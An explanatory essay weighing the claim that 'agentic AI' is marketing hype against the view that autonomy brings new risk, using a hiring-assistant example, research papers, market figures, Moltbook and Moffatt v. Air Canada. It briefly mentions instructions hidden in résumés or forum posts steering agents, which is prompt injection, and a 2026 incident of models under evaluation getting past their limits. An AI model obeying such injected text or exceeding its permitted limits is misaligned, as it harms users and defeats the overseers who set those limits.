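# Is "agentic AI" a new kind of risk? The charge of hype and the reply that autonomy matters most

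## What is the dispute about?

An AI agent is software in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, usually by calling other programs. Most agents use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies sell these products as "agentic AI" and also use the name for much simpler software. People disagree about whether agents bring a new kind of risk. Critics of AI hype say that "agentic" is largely a marketing term and that the harms agents cause are familiar ones, such as biased decisions and false outputs. Many AI safety researchers argue that the risk changes when a system acts without anyone checking each step.

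The disagreement is easier to see with a hiring assistant sold in two versions. The scoring version scores each application against the job posting, and a recruiter uses the scores to decide whom to call. The acting version reads the applications, sends rejections to some applicants, and writes to the others and books their interviews. The recruiter then finds the interviews already on the calendar. Both versions could use the same language model.

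Products close to each version are already on sale. Workday, which makes personnel software, has a feature that compares a résumé with a job posting. LinkedIn released its hiring agents in October 2024. They create job postings, manage a pipeline of candidates, draft messages and schedule interviews, according to the AI Agent Index's *LinkedIn Talent Agents*. SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks* quotes LinkedIn's promise that recruiters would stay "in the loop", so by the company's own description the product stops short of the acting version.

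A critic of hype would probably start with the version that only scores applicants, because job applicants say that software of this kind has already harmed them. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026) reports that one man accuses Workday's screening software of blocking him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim against the company. Workday replies that there is no evidence its AI scored them, and that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". These are allegations, but a critic would say that they raise the right questions, which are whether the software treats some groups worse and who is responsible if it does. Neither question requires a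 theory of agents. The critic would add that an employer who buys the version that acts gets the same scores plus a program that sends email, however it is marketed.

A safety researcher would ask what can go wrong in the acting version before anyone notices. In the scoring version, a bad score has no effect until a recruiter uses it, but the acting version sends a rejection letter based on it and can repeat the error for thousands of people overnight. Because the software also has access to a mailbox and a calendar, a mistake, or a line of text that an applicant hides in a résumé, could set off actions that nobody at the company intended.

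The two versions can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States, who overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. But one described a process in which an AI agent approved 15% of applicants and the recruiter passed them on to interview "almost blindly". Twenty-two interviews cannot show how common this is, but when a recruiter approves everything, the scoring version works much like the acting version. Human review does seem to help when people actually do it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI-only lists, and that more deliberation made them fairer still.

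### How an agent works

The mechanism is simple, and both sides describe it in much the same way. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set it out for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

1. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, puts together a prompt. The prompt is a text that contains the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the programs ("tools") available.
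2. The model produces more text. This is either a message to the user or a request to run one of the tools.
3. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another request.

That final message is the stopping condition. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it gets there.

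In the acting version of the hiring assistant, the first prompt might contain the job description, an instruction to fill six interview slots, and three tools for opening applications, sending email and editing the calendar. The model produces a request to open the first application, and the harness opens it and pastes the contents into the prompt. The model then produces a request to send a rejection email, the mail program sends the email, and a line confirming delivery goes into the prompt. After some hours, the model produces a sentence such as "All six interviews are booked", and the loop ends. The scoring version needs no loop because the model runs once for each applicant, taking in a résumé and producing a score.

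At each step, the model only produces text. The effects of that text depend on which programs the harness will run, so much of an agent's power to do harm comes from the ordinary software around the model. Codex limits this power in two ways. The harness gives the model written instructions about which folders it may change and when it should ask the user before running a command. It also runs its own command tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a command can touch and whether it can reach the network. The sandbox does not cover external tools that users connect, which must enforce their own limits.

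### Capability, permissions, autonomy and agency

Much of the argument about agents goes wrong because people use these four words for one another.

Capability is how well a system can do a task, whatever freedom it has. Permissions are the accounts, data and tools that it may use. Companies routinely separate the two for staff, who may be able to do a job alone but still need approval first. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use that comparison in a scheme for AI agents at ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. Under the scheme, capability sets only an upper limit on an agent's freedom, and the company decides how much to allow by asking how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. A coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled project passes that test fairly easily because the old version is still there,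 but an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant does not.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) has a similar scheme for recruiting, which grades automation in five steps from A0 (extracting or rewriting text) to A4 (contacting people or changing outside systems). The scoring version belongs at A1, which covers predictions and rankings over a fixed set of candidates, and the acting version belongs at A4. The scheme separately records whether a system may observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval, or execute it. None of the 40 works coded in the paper establishes that a system can safely make the final hiring decision. This is a gap in the evidence, not a finding of danger, but it may matter to an employer about to switch on the acting version.

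Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as something developers choose, and they define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

- operator, who runs the work and calls on the agent for help
- collaborator, who shares the planning and the tasks with it
- consultant, who gives advice while the agent does most of the work
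- approver, who steps in only at risky or blocked points
- observer, who watches and can stop it

The same hiring assistant could run at any of these levels without a change to its underlying model. High levels of autonomy are already in use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. It names six business platforms whose deployed agents can start a task on their own when an email arrives or a database changes, then finish it with no person involved. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test how well an agent performs but provide little information about how often it stops to ask.

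Agency is the hardest of the four words to define. In this debate it means the degree to which a system pursues goals by means nobody told it to use, and it implies neither consciousness nor moral responsibility. Later researchers most often borrow the account that Chan, Salganik and colleagues gave in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They list four characteristics, and a system has more agency the more of them it shows, particularly in combination. They decline to classify systems as agents or non-agents.

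| Characteristic | Definition | Scoring version | Acting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it | Low: the task is to produce a score | Higher: "fill six slots" leaves the steps open |
| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world with no human in between | Low, if the recruiter really reads the applications | High: the letters go out |
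| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if its design or training aimed at a particular measurable objective | Present: a score that predicts a good match | Present: filled interview slots |
| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or its predictions reach far ahead | Low: each score stands alone | Some: each booking changes what is left to offer |

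Autonomy, in this scheme, corresponds most closely to directness of impact, though it overlaps somewhat with the other characteristics. Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference between autonomy and agency with factory robots, many of which are highly autonomous because they run for long periods with no human operator. But the robots work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues conclude that they "are autonomous but do not have agency". The example shows that a machine can run unattended for months and still do only what someone specified, although "very little agency" would fit the scheme better, since it treats agency as a matter of degree.

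In Feng and colleagues' software example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user has more agency and less autonomy. This ties agency to the range of tools, which other writers would treat as a matter of permissions. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, write of agents as "more or less autonomous (or agentic)", as if the words were interchangeable. So when one author writes that AI has no agency and another that its agency is growing, they may not disagree about any actual machine.

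### Who holds which position

Critics who see hype argue that a language model is still a language model when a program calls it repeatedly, and that programmers were writing planning loops long before anyone sold "agentic AI". LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) conclude in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that the novelty lies mostly in the relabelling. On this view, the label helps to sell ordinary software and makes it easier to blame the product instead of the company behind it. Critics also worry that talk about what agents might do one day takes attention from the bias and errors in systems that people already use. They can make these arguments and still hold that agents do harm, for example by acting on biased scores, and they want the makers to answer for that harm.

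Safety researchers mostly accept the description of the loop but draw a different conclusion from it. A chatbot usually does harm when a person acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote. An agent can do the harm itself, and Staufer and colleagues give the example of an agent that hacks websites. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) states that a system gains autonomy only when outside direction and oversight become less frequent or weaker. This is nearly true by definition, and it does not establish how many mistakes the missing oversight would have caught. Some researchers, including Mitchell and colleagues, conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

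The arguments are easier to sort into two camps than the people who make them. Margaret Mitchell co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), one of the best-known critiques of large language models. She is also the first author of the paper against fully autonomous agents, which cites "Stochastic Parrots" for the ethical problems that agents share with the models inside them. Sasha Luccioni co-wrote the paper on autonomous agents too and, the following year, the one on relabelling. Her two positions are compatible, since the earlier paper is about how much control people hand over and expresses doubt that AI systems have agency in the philosophers' sense at all, while the later one is about a word and what it does for those who use it.

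Those who think autonomy matters most also accept some of the critics' points. Chan and colleagues presented their four characteristics at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and describe their work as a continuation of research on automated decisions. They insist that agency in software does not shift responsibility away from people. They agree with most of what is said by writers who call AI agency a myth that masks human responsibility, but draw the opposite conclusion, that if we rule out agency in machines from the start, we will not notice when we give up our own. Staufer and colleagues warn in a footnote that words like "agentic" and "pursue" can mislead by making software sound human. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) lists biased and false outputs among the risks that agents inherit from their base models, before turning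 to the risks that come from acting.

The dispute mixes several questions. People disagree about whether "agentic AI" is more than a label, who is responsible for what such software does, whether talk of agents draws attention away from bias and errors, and whether the harms are new or only larger. They also disagree about whether more autonomy means more risk and whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents.

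## Is "agentic AI" a marketing label?

The charge of hype is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The mechanism is old, because programmers have long written software that takes a step, checks the result and takes another.
2. The word "agent" suggests much more than that mechanism.
3. Companies that sell the software gain when buyers believe the suggestion.
4. So the novelty that the companies claim is inflated.

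All three premises are largely true, and the conclusion is modest because it concerns only what companies claim. A stronger conclusion, that nothing important has changed, needs evidence about what the software does.

### What the word suggests

LaCroix and colleagues give a careful version of the argument. They start from polysemy, which is when one word has several related meanings. "Newspaper" can mean a printed paper or the company that publishes it, and this misleads nobody. They call polysemy strategic when a speaker benefits from using a word with two meanings at once, either because different audiences understand it differently or because the speaker can later deny having meant one of them.

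LaCroix and colleagues use the term "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for a pattern they find in AI. A research field gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition. The public hears the familiar meaning and is impressed. When someone objects that the software doesn't do what the word ordinarily means, the speaker claims to have meant only the technical definition. LaCroix and colleagues find the same pattern in "hallucination", "reasoning", "introspection" and "alignment".

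In everyday use, an agent is someone who pursues goals, deliberates, forms intentions and can deserve blame. LaCroix and colleagues describe a technical use in which an agent is a program that maps inputs to outputs, possibly in a loop. They quote Google's description of agents as systems that show "reasoning, planning, and memory" and have "a level of autonomy". An engineer could defend each of those words in its technical sense, but most readers would understand them in their everyday sense.

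Companies now advertise agents to the general public in similar language. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents its assistant as the "World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone". OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises assistants, called Dots, that "find ways to help before you ask". In one useful but less dramatic example from OpenAI, the software notices that a television its user bought has become $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and gets the user's approval before the one step that matters, starting a refund request. The word "proactive" would also describe a program that spent the user's money without asking.

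LaCroix and colleagues count a use of language as strategic if its misleading effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it, whatever the speaker intends. They do not accuse anyone in particular of lying. This makes the theory more plausible, since engineers, journalists and investors can all spread a misleading word in good faith. It also makes the charge of glosslighting very easy to bring, because it can apply even to a company that sincerely means the technical definition. The word "strategic" is slightly awkward here, because it suggests a plan to most readers and the paper's technical sense requires none, though LaCroix and colleagues do explain their definition in the main text.

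LaCroix and colleagues concede in a footnote that "agent" has a legitimate technical history in reinforcement learning (training software by reward), robotics and decision theory, where it means a system that selects actions in response to its surroundings. So marketing departments did not invent the term. LaCroix and colleagues object to the drift between that minimal sense and the everyday one, which lets people forget that designers specified the system.

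Their paper is a philosophical analysis based on examples, so it does not show how many buyers the word misleads. It cites research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to the technology. That finding fits the theory, but it concerns AI in general, not the word "agent".

Evidence that sellers gain from the label is easier to find. LaCroix and colleagues point out that evocative terms help researchers publish, journalists write headlines and start-ups raise money. But some of the gains depend on the product working. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. To collect that fee, Meta needs software that can get through a checkout, not just a renamed chatbot, so the profit motive alone is no reason to think the product can't do what the label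 claims.

In March 2025, Margaret Mitchell joined the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, two prominent critics of AI hype, on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, to discuss what agents are, what they can and cannot do, and what people should worry about. They called the episode "'AI' Agents, A Single Point of Failure". In engineering, a single point of failure is one part whose breakdown stops a whole system, so the concern in the title is about how people build and connect software, regardless of what they call it.

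### Agent washing

Glosslighting means using labels that are technically defensible but still mislead. Agent washing is cruder, since it means selling ordinary automation or chatbots as AI agents. Selling the scoring version of the hiring assistant as a "hiring agent" would be agent washing, because the software only produces scores. There would be some justification for giving the acting version that name, though critics could still object that "agent" makes it sound like a junior recruiter.

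In a commonly cited estimate from June 2025, the technology advisory firm Gartner (2025) wrote that only about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, that would be less than 7%. Gartner accused many of the others of "agent washing", or rebranding AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes) as agents.

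Gartner's announcement does not explain how the company arrived at its figure of 130 genuine vendors. It contains no list of vendors, no exact total and no test for deciding which vendors were genuine. It does report a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but that poll covered investment in agentic AI, not whether products were genuine. In the poll, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly and 42% said it had invested conservatively. The figure of 130 is best read as an informed guess about the market in mid-2025 by analysts who talk to many vendors.

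The boundary is not very firm either. Two months later, Gartner (2025) described "agentwashing" more narrowly, as calling an AI assistant an agent when it depends on human input and does not operate independently. Its example of a real agent was a security program that scans network traffic for threats and starts a response. By this test, a program that blocks suspicious traffic by itself might be an agent even though a much more capable chatbot that drafts replies is not.

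In May 2026, Gartner set out a clearer test of autonomy in a warning about supply chain planning software (Gartner, 2026). Truly autonomous planning software would generate the plans, select the best one and carry it out with no human intervention. Gartner's analyst Jan Snoeckx said that most current "agentic" features in this market instead interpret questions, make recommendations or hold a conversation. Gartner thought vendors who promised full autonomy before 2027 were overstating what was possible. This test is more useful to a buyer than Gartner's earlier count of 130 vendors, because a buyer can ask a vendor which of the three steps its product performs.

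Gartner has an interest in the boom, because it sells advice about agents and does well if its clients believe both that agents matter and that fakes are hard to spot. In the August 2025 announcement in which it warned of agentwashing, it also told software executives that they had three to six months to settle their strategy for agents or risk falling behind. It predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. By June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Gartner declares ‘agentic AI’ the next step function* (2026), the company was predicting that agents would overcome the limits of generative AI used alone. Gartner's interest does not make its warnings false, but it is a reason to ask how it produced its figures.

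Critics of hype can fairly cite Gartner for the claim that many products did not deserve the name "agentic AI". But Gartner assumed that some vendors were real when it estimated how many were fake, so its estimate does not show that all agents are relabelled chatbots.

### Moltbook

In early 2026, the gap between what AI agents did and what people saw in them was unusually wide. At the end of January, Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, launched Moltbook. It looks like the discussion site Reddit but is meant for AI agents, which can post and reply once a person gives them access. The agents appeared to found a religion called "Crustafarianism" and to discuss the end of the "age of humans". Elon Musk saw the "very early stages of singularity", the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to advance beyond human control. Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, called the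 activity on Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Others suggested that the agents were organising themselves, or even plotting against their owners.

Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026), in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*, answered these claims in turn. They argued that the site's count of more than 1.5 million agents was misleading, because one person could register many agents and people could post while appearing to be agents. They attributed the agents' conversations to the way chatbots are trained. Chatbots learn from large amounts of human conversation, including Reddit, so a chatbot that receives text resembling a Reddit thread will produce text resembling a Reddit reply, without needing any plan or belief. They also argued that readers themselves had supplied the impression that something new was emerging from the crowd, and compared this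 with earlier research in which apparently "emergent" abilities of AI models turned out to depend on the measure the researchers had chosen.

It is still hard to tell how much of the activity on Moltbook was human. Muldowney and colleagues cite reporting by MIT Technology Review that people were much more involved than the site's promoters suggested, but they give no figure for the human share of posts. They note that nobody knew how much of the text came from models responding to each other and how much from people steering their models directly. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, or nearly 90 agents for each person. This suggests that far fewer people were involved than the number of agents implies, but it does not show who wrote any particular post.

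Wiz could count the owners because Moltbook's database was open to outsiders, who could read and change its contents, including the keys that let a program post as a particular agent. This security flaw was an ordinary mistake in setting up a website and had nothing to do with machines becoming conscious. But an agent that reads Moltbook puts other accounts' posts into its own prompt, and some of these agents could run programs on their owners' computers. Anyone who could alter the posts might have been able to influence what those programs did.

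Muldowney and colleagues were right that the religion and the plots on Moltbook were hype, but they went too far when they wrote that everything about it was. They describe an agent as a language model whose output can launch other programs on a user's computer. That description shows, as they intended, that agents are not a breathtaking technology. It also shows why a site full of text from strangers could be dangerous to the people who connected their agents to it.

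### Can old parts have new effects?

LaCroix and colleagues compare the loop that runs an agent with established designs such as planning loops and finite-state controllers. In a finite-state controller, such as the software in a simple lift, a programmer lists every situation in advance and writes a rule for moving from each one to the next. With a language model in the loop, the text the model produces determines the next step, so the system can take steps that nobody listed.

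That difference is compatible with everything LaCroix and colleagues establish about the loop. They are probably right that putting a language model into the old designs takes "minimal additional engineering", but we can infer little about the size of the effect from the amount of engineering. Someone who already has the scoring version of the hiring assistant needs to add only a loop and mailbox access to make it send the letters itself.

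Part of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomy". LaCroix and colleagues argue that agents' apparent initiative comes from a program calling the model repeatedly, not from autonomy. They are right if autonomy means the kind of self-direction a person has. But safety researchers usually mean only how much a system does unsupervised, and calling the model repeatedly lets the system do more.

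LaCroix and colleagues recommend a test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in the 1970s that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as GOAL and UNDERSTAND and then believed the names. He advised them to use a meaningless label, such as G0034, and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something. In the same spirit, LaCroix and colleagues suggest replacing "agent" with a plain description of the parts: a model inside a control loop, plus memory, tools and a rule for choosing the next task.

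Some claims about agents are less convincing without the word "agent". "The agents are plotting against their owners" becomes much weaker as "The models in control loops are plotting against their owners", because the original got most of its force from the word. The claim that unchecked action can do damage does not depend on it. Suppose a system called G0034 read 3,000 job applications overnight and sent 2,900 rejection letters that nobody had checked. Whatever we call the system, the applicants have lost their chance at the job, and the employer has to work out which letters were wrong.

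The test does not measure how well these systems work, and on that question the evidence from 2025 mostly favoured the critics. The Information recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expected agents to join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 for jobs such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. Its use peaked around the launch at four million paying users a week, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users at the time. It missed some of OpenAI's internal goals, including one for 10% of all ChatGPT users to use it. Gartner's analyst Anushree Verma said in June 2025 that current models lacked the maturity to pursue complex business goals on their own or to follow nuanced instructions over time.

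Those judgements no longer describe how widely people use agents. Early in 2026, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, had 1.6 million weekly users, according to the company's *Scaling AI for everyone*. In July the company said that Codex and a newer product for office tasks, ChatGPT Work, had passed 10 million users between them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Both figures come from OpenAI, and they are not quite comparable because the second covers an extra product.

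Personal agents spread quickly as well. Meta announced Muse on September 8, 2026, and six weeks later more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Accounts are easy to create and forget, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that about 25% of the people who had created a Muse now used it every day, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the same announcement. That would be roughly 2.5 million people, while Meta's older apps have 3.64 billion daily users worldwide. People also trust Muse with their money and correspondence. Zuckerberg described purchases of more than $200 and said that connecting the agent to email and calendars was another popular use.

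On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened Dots, previously limited to a $100 plan, to its $20-a-month subscribers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI attributes the wider release to cheaper models. It says one of its newer models costs about a seventh as much as an earlier one on the harder tasks in LifeVal, its own test of everyday errands such as booking classes and ordering groceries. More than 100 million individual and business users now pay for ChatGPT, according to 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*. The number using Dots is probably far lower. 송 also reports that AI accounted for under 1% of Black Friday payments.

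Usage is only indirect evidence of ability, because people try things that fail and companies choose flattering numbers to publish. Still, someone who uses the software every day, or lets it spend $200, has probably seen it complete a few tasks. For products such as Codex and Muse, it is hard to argue that "agent" is just a new name for a chatbot. That may be true of many other products called agents, and advertisements for the ones that work can exaggerate what they do.

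### Critics who grant that agents are useful

Some critics have changed their argument as the software has improved. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) accepts that agents can write code to solve a problem and keep rewriting it until it works. He expects more hype, because OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public, but also real advances. He warns fellow critics that memes about chatbot mistakes are funny but do not reflect most users' experience. Dismissing agents also undercuts critics' other arguments, because systems that do not work would not threaten anyone's job.

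He still describes language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that reproduce likely patterns from their training data. He calls an agentic system a "stochastic flock", in which the output of one run feeds the next. The comparison is meant to show that the old problems remain and can now compound, and that errors may build up unnoticed until something breaks. He imagines a rural town that uses AI-written code to schedule rubbish collection, then finds that the program has been sending the requests to a spreadsheet that it deletes every night.

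His main example of something new that agents produce is "slopware", software that AI writes faster than anyone can properly review it. It can do harm without being malicious. A household finance calculator might work for the single man who asked for it, then lead a single mother into overdraft fees because of one hard-coded number. Agents also use more computing power than software built for a single purpose, because a small change to a program can trigger many model runs.

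Salvaggio argues less convincingly that code from agents is harder to trace or audit than a single output from a model. The prompt that an agent builds up as it works can serve as a fairly complete record, and a programmer can test code in ways that nobody can test an essay. The difficulty is more likely to be volume. If an agent produces a thousand lines while its user is at lunch, the user may never read the record. That is a good reason to worry about agents, and it depends on how quickly they work and how little people check.

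Liberal Currents' *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* goes further and questions whether hype is the right target. The essay defines AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something it cannot do, or will not soon be able to do. Calling something hype is therefore a technical claim about whether it works. But a tool can do harm whether or not it works, and some of its users may not need it to work well.

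The essay discusses "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of non-citizens over what they have written. The programme will flag some people by mistake, but the essay argues that this does not defeat its purpose, because people who cannot predict whom it will flag have more reason to keep quiet. The essay also argues that an employer can hold down wages with software that is not as good as its staff, as long as it can make replacement seem possible or sell a somewhat worse service at a much lower price. OpenAI sells a platform for managing what it calls "AI coworkers", and on this view, a phrase that works as a sales pitch to investors may also sound like a threat to employees.

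The essay is about AI in general and argues from examples, so its claim about wages is a prediction. It also accepts that correcting false claims remains important. Accuracy matters a great deal to some people who use or depend on agents. A company that believes an exaggerated advertisement may give an unreliable program access to its payroll, and in that case correcting the advertisement's claims would prevent the harm. The essay's argument is stronger when the tool's mistakes harm someone other than the buyer. An employer might know that its hiring agent rejects one good applicant in ten and still keep it because it is cheaper than paying recruiters.

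## Does calling software an agent hide who is responsible?

Suppose one of the good applicants the hiring agent rejected complains, and the employer replies that the agent made the decision. The reply may be accurate about what the software did, but it leaves out the people who bought the software, gave it a mailbox and chose not to read its letters. Critics argue that the word "agent" invites such replies, and many add that software has no agency. Chan and colleagues share the worry about blame but think that agency in software is real.

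### The argument that machine agency is a myth

*Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) made the argument before anyone sold agents built on language models. It traces part of the problem to the word "autonomous". Suppose a program buys shares in the best company on a list. If two companies tie, one version of the program asks its owner to choose and another picks at random. A computer scientist would call the second version more autonomous, meaning only that it decides what to do while it runs, without asking anyone. Johnson and Verdicchio think most people take the word to mean that a machine has free will and interests of its own.

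They also describe "sociotechnical blindness", the tendency to overlook the people who design, launch, monitor and maintain a system. To counter it, they propose using "AI system" to mean the program together with those people and the institutions around them. They argue that designers control what such programs do, because a program cannot go beyond its instructions and hardware. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may take a surprising path across the floor but will not fly, and Microsoft's Twitter chatbot picked up racial slurs from users but did not learn to use internet banking.

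It is now hard to argue that designers control everything an agent does within the limits set for it. A programming agent can write and run a program that its designers never saw, and with the right password it might well use internet banking. Someone still decides what the agent may run and which accounts it may open, so people remain responsible for those limits.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to treat agency as a status that people grant to others, rather than a property of a machine. In their account, agency involves flexibility, which covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. It also involves accountability, which means others can praise or blame the agent, recognise its rights and duties, and ask it for reasons.

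Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the mid-1990s. All six included some flexibility, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability. Because they picked definitions they considered exemplary, the comparison shows that some influential researchers left accountability out, but it can't show how common this was.

To show what current products lack, Timaite and Castelle ask whether users would blame an agent for a failure, consider it truly answerable, or give it a gift and expect one in return. A model can generate an explanation of its output when asked, but the explanation may have little to do with how it produced that output. They conclude that current products, though often called "agents", have little agency in their sense of the word.

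Timaite and Castelle also point to a motive for calling a model an agent. If the public sees it as one, people can blame an opaque neural network instead of the company that built it. If the law made AI agents legal persons, companies could also avoid liability for their products' actions, which Timaite and Castelle call "agency washing." The term resembles "agent washing," but in agency washing the company gains by escaping blame. They don't expect AI agents to become legal persons in the near future.

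In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) takes the more traditional view that agency requires intention, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. By that definition, AI systems are tools, and calling them agents "only diverts from the actually responsible organizations" that build, buy and deploy them.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, proposes "delegated human agency" as a better description of agentic AI. People define the objective, limits and stopping conditions, and the software selects and carries out operations within them. Fenoglio accepts that software can work too fast for anyone to supervise and can reach its objective by a route nobody foresaw, but he argues that people remain accountable even when they temporarily lose control. He applies this to a July 2026 incident in which models under evaluation got past their intended limits before anyone intervened.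 In his view, people had to answer for the breach because they had set the objective and the permissions.

### The reply from Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" partly to dispute what they call the "somewhat prevalent view" that developers have full control over their systems, and they quote Johnson and Verdicchio as an example of that view. They illustrate the loss of control with a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and takes the notes. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, so its user no longer chooses which papers matter. Chan and colleagues argue that this loss of control differs from a bug because the system is doing what its makers wanted.

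Chan and colleagues borrow their account of responsibility from principal-agent theory, a part of economics about how one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent). The principal is still responsible, even though it does not specify every step and the agent may have different information and incentives. They compare the makers and users of AI with employers whom courts hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They would also look beyond individuals to the commercial pressures and company cultures that push developers to hurry.

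The two sides agree more about the facts of software than their conclusions suggest. Johnson and Verdicchio define AI research as designing programs that can reach a goal without a human having fully specified their course of action. That is almost exactly what Chan and colleagues call underspecification, the first of their four characteristics of agency. Fenoglio's distinction between control and accountability also serves much the same purpose as Chan and colleagues' distinction between agency and responsibility.

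Delegation does not rule out agency either. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a "delegated agent" as one to which a principal has transferred a limited capacity to perceive, decide and act, while the principal keeps the authority set out in a mandate. A human estate agent fits that description quite well.

### What each side would have to show

The critics who call agency a myth are right only if agency requires accountability or conscious intention. By that definition, present software has no agency, but this does not refute Chan and colleagues, who deliberately left both out of their definition. Timaite and Castelle argue that it makes no sense to say that a machine's agency is "increasing", since agency depends on how others treat it. But we don't have to decide how to treat the hiring assistant to check whether it sends letters without approval and whether anyone told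 it which steps to take. They have a good case that "agency" is a poor name for those features, but they have not shown that the features do not exist.

To establish that the word hides responsibility, someone would have to show that customers, courts or regulators blame a company less when it calls its software an agent. The critics have established a motive but not this effect, and some of the research cited in this debate suggests otherwise. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents tended to place moral responsibility on the developers. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite experimental research suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people are more likely to look for a human to hold accountable. Both findings concern robots rather than hiring software, and neither shows how the label affects blame, so the question is still open.

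Chan and colleagues' view that people stay responsible is plausible as a claim about who ought to answer for harm, but whether anyone does answer depends on the law. Their comparison with negligent hiring gives them too little support, because the claimant in such a case must show that the employer was careless. An employer who chose its hiring agent carefully might owe nothing. Vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for what employees do wrong at work even if the employer took care, would fit their argument better. Timaite and Castelle mention legal scholars who think it could cover AI agents, which have no money of their own to pay damages. But vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by the employee, and it is unclear what would count as a wrong by a program.

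The comparison with employees has another limit. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that institutions can impose consequences on people they delegate work to, but that these consequences do not bind software in the same way. Engineers can alter or restrict a program, but a recruiter who fears losing her job has a reason to be careful that the hiring assistant lacks. More of the burden therefore falls on whoever deploys the assistant.

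### What happens in law

The best-known attempt to avoid responsibility for a machine's statement failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal in British Columbia read this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website.

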